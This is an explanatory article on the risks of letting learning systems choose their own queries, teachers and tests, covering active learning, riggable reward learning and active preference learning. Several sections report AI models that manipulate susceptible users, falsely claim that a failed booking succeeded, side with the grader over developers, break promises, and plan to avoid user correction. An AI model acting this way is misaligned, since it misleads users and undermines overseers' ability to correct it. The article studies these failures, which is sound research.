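# Risks of letting a learning system choose the situations it is taught and tested in

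## What a learner can choose, and what the choice buys

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from labelled examples, practice tasks, scores and human judgements. Usually someone else chooses these for the system in advance. A large branch of research lets the system make some of the choices itself, mainly to save money, because labels can be very expensive. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that transcribing speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording, so one minute of talk takes a trained linguist nearly seven hours. A learner (here, any system being trained or tested) that asks only for the labels it needs could save much of that time. But making these choices also gives the learner some influence over what it is taught and the grade it gets.

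### Queries, practice tasks and tests

A learner may choose its queries, the questions it puts to a teacher, such as "What is in this photograph?" or "Which of these two answers is better?" The teacher is often a person but can be a laboratory instrument. In active learning, the learner, or a rule based on the learner's state, selects which training examples get labelled.

A learner may also choose the tasks it practises on, whose sequence forms its curriculum. A chess program that picks its next opponent does this in a small way. Finally, a learner may help choose the tests that measure what it can do. The cautious default is a held-out test, a fixed set of cases that the learner neither chose nor trained on. Adaptive tests, which select each question based on the learner's earlier answers, are already somewhat less cautious.

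How freely the learner can choose also varies. A restricted learner picks from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. It trains on a few labelled ones, ranks the pool, requests a label for the example it is least certain about, and trains again. A freer learner generates its own examples. Settles describes an attempt from 1992 in which a network for reading handwriting generated the images it wanted labelled. Many of them contained no recognisable symbol, so the human annotators could not label them.

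At the wide end, the learner acts in the world to bring about a situation. Settles's example is a "robot scientist" that designed yeast experiments and ran them with a laboratory robot to find out which mutants would grow in which mixtures of nutrients. Letting it invent experiments worked well because the yeast supplied the ground truth, a correct answer fixed by something outside the learner. The robot spent a hundredth as much on materials as it would have on randomly generated experiments, and a third as much as it would have by always running the cheapest experiment. But acting also brings a new kind of risk, because a badly chosen action has effects whether or not the learner learns anything from it. By comparison, a badly chosen photograph wastes a minute of an annotator's time.

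### Rewards and policies

Learners that act usually train by reinforcement learning. They try something, receive a numerical score, and adjust to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, writes as a function from the observed situation to the action taken. The reward function is the rule that does the scoring, and in chess it can simply give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody can write down such a rule for "a helpful answer", so developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and use those preferences to fit a reward model that estimates the score. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

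This process involves two choices, which actions to take and which feedback to collect. Zhu focuses on settings where the learner sees the reward only for the action it took, so its policy also determines what data it gets. The reward model depends on which feedback somebody collected. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers the case where one can choose that feedback too, by deciding which type of expert to ask for a demonstration, and in which environment, before knowing what the expert will do.

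### Finding a cut-off with ten questions

In a row of 1,000 positions, every position below some cut-off is labelled "no", and every position from the cut-off upward is labelled "yes". A learner that may choose its queries starts by asking for the label of position 500. Either answer rules out half of the possible cut-offs, and the learner next queries the middle of those that remain. Ten queries are enough to find the cut-off, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

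A learner that queries positions at random must happen to pick both the last "no" and the first "yes". That takes about 670 queries on average if it never repeats a position, and about 1,500 if it can repeat them.

The number of labels a learner needs to find a cut-off depends on ε, the acceptable error rate on new cases. After n random labels, the gap that contains the cut-off holds roughly one case in n, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels. If the learner chooses which cases to label, each label halves the gap, and it needs only about log(1/ε). In Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*, binary search takes about 20 labels where random labelling takes a million. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, for cut-offs, exactly log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can replace m random ones.

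Choosing examples helps less on real tasks. In Settles's example of sorting baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 chosen labels gave 81% accuracy and 30 random ones gave 73%. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) measured a gain of only 1–4% over random selection on three image datasets. Training on altered copies of the labelled images, or using the unlabelled ones, gained up to 60%. Choosing which images to label still added a little on top of these methods, so it looks more useful as a final improvement than as the main solution to scarce data, at least for images.

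Noisy answers are one reason for the gap between theory and practice. If a teacher gets one answer in ten wrong at random, wherever the query falls, the learner can repeat each query a few times and follow the majority. Noise is a bigger problem when answers close to the cut-off are nearly random, because binary search makes nearly all its queries there. Zhu cites a classical lower bound according to which active learning offers no improvement under high noise. However, Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that active learning always keeps some advantage, by a factor proportional to the lowest error rate that any available rule can reach.

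These two results are compatible. Call that lowest error rate ν. In the bounds Dasgupta surveys, the term that dominates at high precision grows as ν/ε² for randomly drawn examples and ν²/ε² for chosen ones. The growth is no longer logarithmic, but choosing still reduces the number of labels needed to about ν times as many. If ν is 1%, the learner may need a hundredth of the labels, constants aside, but if ν is 30% it needs about a third, and the constants can easily cancel that saving. On 21 datasets, Mussmann and Liang (2018) likewise found that the saving shrank as the final classifier's error rate rose.

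The other reason is a wrong model class, meaning that none of the rules the learner can choose from is correct. In Dasgupta's example, the cases lie along a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of them. The first group is all "no", the second all "yes", the third "no" in its lower half and "yes" in its upper half, and the fourth all "yes", so no single cut-off classifies every case correctly.

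The learner starts with a few random labels, which will probably come from the two big outer groups, and its provisional cut-off lands in the third group. From then on it asks only about cases near that cut-off, so it never asks about the second group and settles on a rule with 5% error, no matter how many labels it gets. A cut-off between the first and second groups would have had 2.5% error. Dasgupta's remedy is to keep considering every cut-off that is still plausible given the answers so far, and to ask about cases where any two of them disagree.

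Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that the damage is worse than in ordinary training because an active learner relies on its model both to select the data and to fit them. This could easily happen with a model of people's values, since nobody knows what form it should take. In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), the learner's chosen queries did worse relative to random ones as an agent's preferences departed further from the assumed form.

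### A test that reads 40% when the truth is 1%

Choosing the test cases also distorts measurement. Suppose a system faces 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hard and the rest easy. If a selection rule that looks for informative cases picks 80 hard ones and 20 easy ones for a test, hard cases make up 80% of the test but only 1% of the cases the system faces.

| | Cases | Error rate | Expected errors | Cases tested | Expected errors in test | Weight per tested case |
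|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 50% | 50 | 80 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Easy | 9,900 | 0.5% | 49.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 495 |

The true error rate is 99.5 in 10,000, or about 1%, but the test shows about 40%, even though every label is correct. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) analysed this bias and ways to remove it in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) applied the correction to evaluation in *Active Testing*. They consider the bias far more harmful there than in training.

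The correction divides each result by the probability with which the case entered the test. With N cases in all, a tested set S, an error score ℓᵢ for case i (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and a selection probability πᵢ, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A hard case had an 80% chance of selection, so it counts 1.25 times. An easy case had a chance of 20 in 9,900, so it counts 495 times. On average, the weighted errors add up to 40 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 495 = 99.5, the correct total. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) had earlier used such weights in training. Farquhar and colleagues developed a version for drawing cases one at a time from a finite pool, where the probabilities change with every draw.

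Their proof requires every case to have some chance of selection. If the rule never picked easy cases, no weighting could recover the errors among them, and the estimate would stay at 0.5%. A simple fix is to occasionally pick cases at random. The method also requires the true selection probabilities, which are easy to get when a known rule selects the cases but much harder to get when the learner selects them by a process nobody can interpret.

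The corrected figure is still unreliable because 20 easy cases represent 9,900. About nine times in ten, the test contains no error on an easy case, and the estimate is about 0.5%, half the true rate. Most of the remaining time it contains exactly one, and the estimate jumps to about 5.5%. The estimates average to the true rate over many tests, but almost any single one is far from it. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 100 cases drawn at random, so this particular choice of cases makes the estimate less precise.

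The problem is the 80–20 split. A classical rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the spread of results within it. Here that means about 7 hard cases and 93 easy ones. The standard error falls to about 0.75 points, which would take around 175 random cases to match. Choosing cases can therefore improve a test's precision, but a good selection is very different from a collection of the hardest cases.

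Results on real systems depend on the same point. By choosing which test examples to label, Kossen and colleagues needed between a quarter and a half as many labels for image classifiers as random testing did. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) typically cut the error of the estimate by 25–50% on text classification. They traced one failure to wrong labels in the dataset.

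However, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that adapted versions of the weighted method did no better than random sampling when models write longer answers. These versions use a smaller model to predict which cases will be hard for the model under test. When it wrongly rates a case as easy, that case gets a low selection probability and a huge weight, and a few such cases dominate the result. Liu and colleagues instead sort the cases into five groups by how much the smaller model's answers vary in meaning, then allocate the labels among the groups using an approximation of Neyman's rule. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labels, a modest gain that does not depend on a few weights.

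The bias can even be useful in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing it improved a linear regression but slightly harmed neural networks. Networks tend to fit their training data too well, which makes them look better than they are, and an excess of hard examples has the opposite effect.

### When the learner has a stake

The cut-off search and the 10,000-case test both assume a learner that does equally well whatever the result. Binary search checks position 500 because it is the middle, and it does no better if the cut-off is at 300 than at 700. In the cases that follow, however, learners train or compete for a score, and their choice of query, task or test can change that score. Three risks recur in these cases.

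Manipulation is steering the teacher or the teaching toward a result that suits the learner. For example, an assistant manipulates its teaching if it may ask either of two supervisors whether a shortcut is acceptable and always asks the lenient one. Researchers call a learning process riggable when the learner can shift the expected result this way.

Unsafe exploration is harm caused by actions a learner takes to find out what they lead to. For example, a warehouse robot testing how fast it can take a corner might tip its load onto someone. Such harm can happen whenever a learner is free to act, even if it has no stake in what it finds out.

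Evaluation gaming is getting a score in a way that stops the score from measuring what it should. For example, a program that recognises the inputs of a coding test and prints memorised outputs gets full marks whether or not it can code.

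## Choosing which teacher to ask

A learner that gets its reward function from people can often ask several of them, and they differ in skill and price. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, measured what a learner gains by choosing whom to ask. In the main example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student. Each day it either names a conference, and the student reads a paper from it, or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one does barely better, and one is almost always right. When the program could choose the professor, it learned the relevance of each kind of paper much more accurately and earned more reward than when the professor was chosen at random. With randomly chosen professors, it usually failed to find the best conference.

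The most accurate teacher is not always the best one to ask. Freedman and colleagues use a standard model of a fallible teacher, in which the probability of preferring item i to item j depends on the difference between their values U and on the teacher's reliability β:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U(i)-U(j))}}.$$

Suppose applied papers are more relevant than benchmark papers by either 3 points or 1 point, and the best conference depends on which. A professor with β = 50 prefers the applied paper almost every time in both cases, so the program cannot learn the size of the gap from the answers. A professor with β = 0.5 prefers it 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% of the time if it is 1, so the program can infer the gap from the rate of mistakes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses a simpler, greedy rule that picks at each step the teacher whose answer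 should move the reward model toward the correct one fastest.

In a second example, Freedman and colleagues simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying cost and accuracy. A program that never paid for a test earned slightly more reward on average than the one that chose its tests, but never identified which vaccine worked best.

In both examples, the teachers have the same values and differ only in reliability and cost. A bad choice of teacher therefore wastes time or money but doesn't change the learner's goal. If the teachers have different values, a learner that chooses its teacher can in effect choose its own goal.

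### A child who asks one parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) built a small formal model of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent which to aim for, and that parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because the example assumes that reward comes more easily to bankers. The child tries to maximise its reward under whichever function it ends up with.

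Armstrong and colleagues describe a reward-learning process by the probabilities P(R | h), where R is a candidate reward function and h is the history, the complete record of what the learner did and observed. In the example, the banker reward function has probability 1 given any history in which a parent says "banker", and likewise for "doctor". Since the history includes the learner's own actions, those actions can affect which goal it learns.

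A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world alone determine the reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible world, this means that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Being unriggable is a weaker condition, which concerns only the average. A reward function is a list of scores, one for each history, so it is possible to average several of them. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the learner can expect to end up with,

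$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onward. Otherwise, it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The parent example can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents beforehand. If the parents always agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world and the child can learn it by asking either one.

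Now suppose that each parent's answer is a separate coin flip. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines which career counts as right. No fact about the world settles the answer independently of that choice, so the process is influenceable.

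Finally, suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable. The child will ask the mother, get 10 instead of 1, and learn nothing from her answer. Armstrong and colleagues note that this is not really learning, since the child picks its own reward function by picking a parent.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues then trained learners on a version of the example set on a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies directly north of the learner's starting square, a stethoscope directly south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The learner asks a parent by entering their square, and only the first answer counts. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent,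 the learner gives the two reward functions equal weight. Armstrong and colleagues judge the results by treating the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the learner does | Reward it counts | Reward by the mother's word | Best possible by the mother's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
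| Two separate coin flips | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the learner could walk straight to the money and earn 9.9. But the banker reward function gets its full weight only once her answer is in the history. The learner therefore walks two squares to the mother and back before taking the money, which wastes four moves but does no other harm, and earns a total of 9.5.

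The result is much worse when both parents would say "doctor". If the learner asked the father and then fetched the stethoscope, its own score would be 0.7. If it asks nobody, the banker reward function keeps half the weight, so the money counts as 5 and the learner's score is 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the move. It therefore takes the money without asking. By the parents' shared opinion, it has earned −0.1, when going directly to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The learner came to avoid both parents without any cunning, because asking had led to a poor score in every training episode where it tried.

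With two coin flips, the learner asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the learner then fetches the wrong object. By its own count it averages 5.2, but its true average is 2.45. Taking the money every time without asking anyone would average 4.9, judged by the mother's answers. The learner chooses the father only to avoid a longer walk, much as the conference program might prefer a cheaper professor, but this backfires here because the father's values differ from the mother's.

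These numbers follow from simple arithmetic on a tiny problem, and the training runs mainly confirm that a standard learning method learns the behaviour. The loss in the coin-flip case also depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were correct, the learner's choice would be ideal. The refusal to ask is a more serious failure because the parents agree, so the learner gets the wrong result whichever parent is treated as correct.

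### Accepting less under every reward function

In a variant of the original example, riggable learning leads the child to make a choice that is worse under both reward functions. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whatever the child's goal turns out to be. Under the banker reward function, asking the mother is now worth 9 and asking the father 10. Under the doctor reward function, the values are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better in both cases. But a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother, because the choice of parent also determines the reward function, and the child therefore compares 9 with 1.

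Armstrong and colleagues say a learner sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows a policy whose every possible outcome is worse than every possible outcome of some other policy, under all the candidate reward functions. They prove that an optimal learner with an unriggable learning process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make an optimal learner do it. A relabelling changes the rewards each candidate function gives, in a way that preserves averages, but keeps the rule that connects histories to candidates. In the parent example, the answers "banker" and "doctor" would still decide the child's goal, but the rewards for the two careers would change.

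The proof builds such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point the learner can choose between two actions, a and b, that lead on average to different reward functions, R₁ and R₂ respectively. Let R₁ give 1 for a and 2 for b, and let R₂ give −1 for a and 0 for b. Action b scores one point higher under both. But taking a leads to R₁ and a reward of 1, while taking b leads to R₂ and a reward of 0, so the learner takes a.

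The theorem guarantees only that a harmful set of rewards exists. The original parent example is riggable, but without the added penalty the child loses nothing, because each reward function gives the same reward whichever parent the child asks. However, people usually have a system learn its reward function because they could not specify it themselves, so they have little reason to assume the rewards will be harmless.

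Unriggable processes avoid this failure but still allow manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether a learner plays White or Black at chess, and the learner is supposed to earn a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance of getting the "White wins" reward function is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the learner earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning. Unriggability prevents the learner from changing how likely each reward function is, but the learner can still change which side it is playing when it gets each one.

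Even uninfluenceability does not guarantee a sensible goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions. The two processes then have the same optimal behaviour, so the chess player still loses on purpose under some uninfluenceable process. For the parents who flip coins, in a world where both would say "banker", the counterpart assigns one and a half times the banker reward function minus half the doctor one, which neither parent would have suggested. Someone still has to choose suitable facts to determine the reward function.

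### What the teacher would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a learner to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The learner can write in a function of its own, whereas it could not change what the envelope contained an hour ago. The fix is to refer instead to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still write in its own function, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

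To apply this idea more generally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and asks which reward function the process would have produced if the learner had followed it:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

On the grid, the default policy is to walk east to the mother, so the correct reward function is the one she would name. A learner with this repair achieves the best possible result in every row of the table. It acts without asking if it is already certain what she would say, and otherwise it asks her, or the father if he always agrees with her. The learner can still choose whom to ask, but the designer, by setting the default policy, has already decided whose answer determines the correct reward function. If the default had been to walk west, it would have been the father's.

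*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares this design with several others. In its example, a learner pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the learner visits the user, who corrects it. The learner can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary learner uses these squares to make both rewarding, then collects everything.

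A counterfactual learner works out what the user would have done if the learner had gone straight to the user and stayed there. It concludes that the reward function would have rewarded collecting diamonds, so it collects them. Another design, direct learning, treats the user's feedback as evidence about the user's wishes, which the learner can't observe. If the learner knows this feedback is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible. Neither learner gains anything by changing the rewards itself.

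Direct and counterfactual learners both still have a reason to seek information, which is usually desirable. But Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive could also lead a learner to interrogate the user by force. Both can also ignore a genuine correction. A counterfactual learner ignores a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. A direct learner needs a model of how people's wishes lead to their feedback, which the designer has to supply because the learner never observes the wishes. If that model is wrong, the learner may dismiss good feedback as uninformative.

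Everitt and colleagues also consider learners that judge every plan by their current reward function. A learner that takes into account how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would last, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the payments, and it ends up collecting diamonds. They suggest combining the second kind of planning with counterfactual or direct learning, so that the learner does not resist people changing the learning process itself.

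These conclusions come from causal diagrams, not trained systems. They also depend on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that feedback affects the world only through what the learner does next. Everitt and colleagues mention that a learner might change its reward function to convince others that it is willing to cooperate, which would break this assumption.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback, because one of the main attractions of having a system learn its goal from people is that they can correct the goal later.

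### Language models and the people who grade them

The learners on these grids plan optimally or nearly so, and their designers gave them an explicit rule for turning answers into goals. Language models have no such rule, so it is unknown whether training gives them similar incentives.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied models that are small and old by current standards. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. User ratings appeal to companies because they cost nothing and reflect what individual users like.

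In one experiment, the model acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drugs, violence or similar things. Only 2% of the users would rate the model well for encouraging them. After training, the model encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could respond in opposite ways to two users whose descriptions differed only in their character traits. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not state that the susceptible users were gullible.

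In another experiment, the model's tool for booking tickets failed. Users gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead. This is a little like the grid learner avoiding both parents, because the model also avoided conversations that would have ended in a bad rating.

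In the therapy experiment, adding ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for telling users what they want to hear, which could make a harmful model look safe.

The users in these experiments were language models following instructions about what to reward, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. So the results show that a training method can find and exploit a small group of susceptible teachers, but they don't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. The model also couldn't choose its teacher, only what to say to the user it was assigned.

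Letting a model choose which annotator to ask could make it easier for the model to target people it can exploit. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate it. But the conference program could choose well only because it had a figure for each professor's reliability. A model that selects annotators in this way needs some information about each one, and the same information could help it find those who are easiest to please.

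More recent evidence comes from a much larger model, OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined four checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would do what the automated grader that scores its work rewards or what its users or developers want when the two conflict.

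It would be simplest to describe the conflict in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the description or may recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. They trained a second copy of the same checkpoint on documents with these preferences reversed. Their measure is the difference

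$$\text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership opposes } f)-\text{rate}(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{leadership wants } f),$$

where f is a feature such as double quotation marks and the rate is how often the model's code has it. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is important because a model that knew only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else liked it too.

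Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the conflict was with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When two of these other parties conflicted, how strongly the checkpoints favored one over the other changed much less during training. The later checkpoints had therefore not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

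The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish the job without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint also responded more strongly to what the grader supposedly rewarded in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

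In a shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give an example that needed no invented documents. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that another group had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other. The second model had also seemed, to the group that trained it, to have learned to cheat less strongly. The measure is less reliable in other cases. A model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users still slightly favoured the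 grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training had not fully worked. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they may not apply to other models or longer work.

Like the child, the late checkpoints tend to follow whichever of two disagreeing authorities they believe gives out the reward. But the child also chose which authority would decide, and the o3 checkpoints had no opportunity to do that. A model might always do what its grader wants without ever trying to get a more lenient grader. One could test this by letting a model choose between a strict and a lenient grader on equal terms during training, and seeing whether it picks the lenient one more often as training goes on. Ordinary training from human feedback cannot test this because, as Freedman and colleagues point out, it does not let the model choose its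 teacher.

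## Choosing which answers people compare

A learning system may control what its teacher sees even if it cannot choose the teacher. When people compare pairs of answers to train a language model, the model usually samples both answers at random. The two are often nearly identical, or one is obviously bad, so the person's judgement adds little. In active preference learning, the model generates more answers than it needs and selects the pair it predicts will be most informative to compare.

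In one popular way of selecting pairs, the learner trains several reward models and asks people about the pair on which the models disagree most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) traces this method to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which also laid the groundwork for training language models on comparisons.

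### One round of questions

In each round, the language model writes several candidate answers to a prompt. This takes little computation and has no effect on the world, whereas a robot would have to carry out its candidate movements or simulate them. A reward model then estimates how much people would like each answer and how uncertain that estimate is. A selection rule picks two answers, and a person chooses between them. The choice updates the reward model, which then trains the language model.

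The reward model turns its scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which is the formula for the fallible professors with β set to 1. If r is the estimated reward, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

An ensemble of reward models is a simple way to estimate uncertainty. The models learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings. Their predictions tend to agree except where the data don't determine which answer is better.

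Suppose someone asks how to remove a coffee stain. Answer A is short and correct, B gives the same advice in other words, C is a long explanation, and D is off topic. An ensemble of two reward models was trained on too few comparisons to establish whether people like long answers. Both models give A and B a reward of 3 and D a reward of 0, but the first gives C a reward of 1 and the second gives it 5.

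| Pair | Reward gap, first model | Reward gap, second model | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Variance | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A or D | 3 | 3 | 95% and 95% | 0 | 0 |
| C or D | 1 | 5 | 73% and 99% | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| A or C | 2 | −2 | 88% and 12% | 0.145 | 0.47 |

A rule that selects the pair with the largest variance between the models' predictions would choose A and C. If the person prefers C, training corrects each model in proportion to its error. The first model gave this result a 12% chance and the second gave it 88%, so the first model's correction is about seven times as large. This brings their predictions closer together.

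The outcome of comparing A with B is just as hard to predict, but only because the person has no reason to prefer either. *Asking Easy Questions*, a robotics paper from 2019, separates these two kinds of unpredictability. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) selects the query with the largest information gain,

$$H(\text{choice})-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{choice}\mid r)\big],$$

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The left term is the learner's overall uncertainty about the choice. The right term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function, which is high when the person finds the question hard. For A and B, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For A and C, the right term is only 0.53, which leaves a gain of 0.47. An older method, called volume removal, looks only for choices that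 the learner cannot predict. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), it therefore ignores whether the person can answer easily.

### A tenfold saving in labels

Earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models reported cutting the number needed by a factor of two to five. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report cutting it by a factor of more than ten. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a copy trained conventionally on 200,000.

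The simulated rater used a reward model based on a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fitted to real human feedback. For each pair of answers, it computed a reward for each answer, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the two rewards into the probability of preferring one answer over the other, and drew the choice at random with that probability.

Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods. Offline training collects all comparisons on answers from the starting model, fits the reward model to them, and then trains the language model. Periodic training repeats this process every 25,600 comparisons, using answers from the latest version of the language model. Online training updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current language model writes sixteen answers, and the rater sees two of them, chosen at random.

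The fourth method, information-directed exploration, works like online training except in how it picks which two of the sixteen answers to show the rater. Each of 100 small networks predicts the outcome of every possible pair, and the learner selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. The networks share most of the reward model, so they add less than 5% to its size.

One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A judgement on the second pair teaches the model more.

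Win rates improve when training moves from offline to online, which shows the effect of frequent updates, and improve again with information-directed exploration, which shows the effect of choosing the pairs. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both gains are large. The factor of ten compares the complete method with offline training, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of it.

Another part comes from a small change to the training rule. Normally, training makes an answer more likely if the reward model expects it to beat the alternative, and less likely otherwise. Models trained online in this way tend to improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Going back to an earlier version of the model or training more slowly gave worse results. This fix does not depend on which pairs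 the rater sees.

They also project that the saving would reach 1,000 times with a million comparisons, which would then do the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. For each method, they fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where w is the win rate after n comparisons and a and b are fitted numbers. The offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many comparisons as they collected. The result is also sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million would be about 230 times. That would still be impressive, but it means the 1,000 is a much less certain number than the 10.

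### When random pairs do as well

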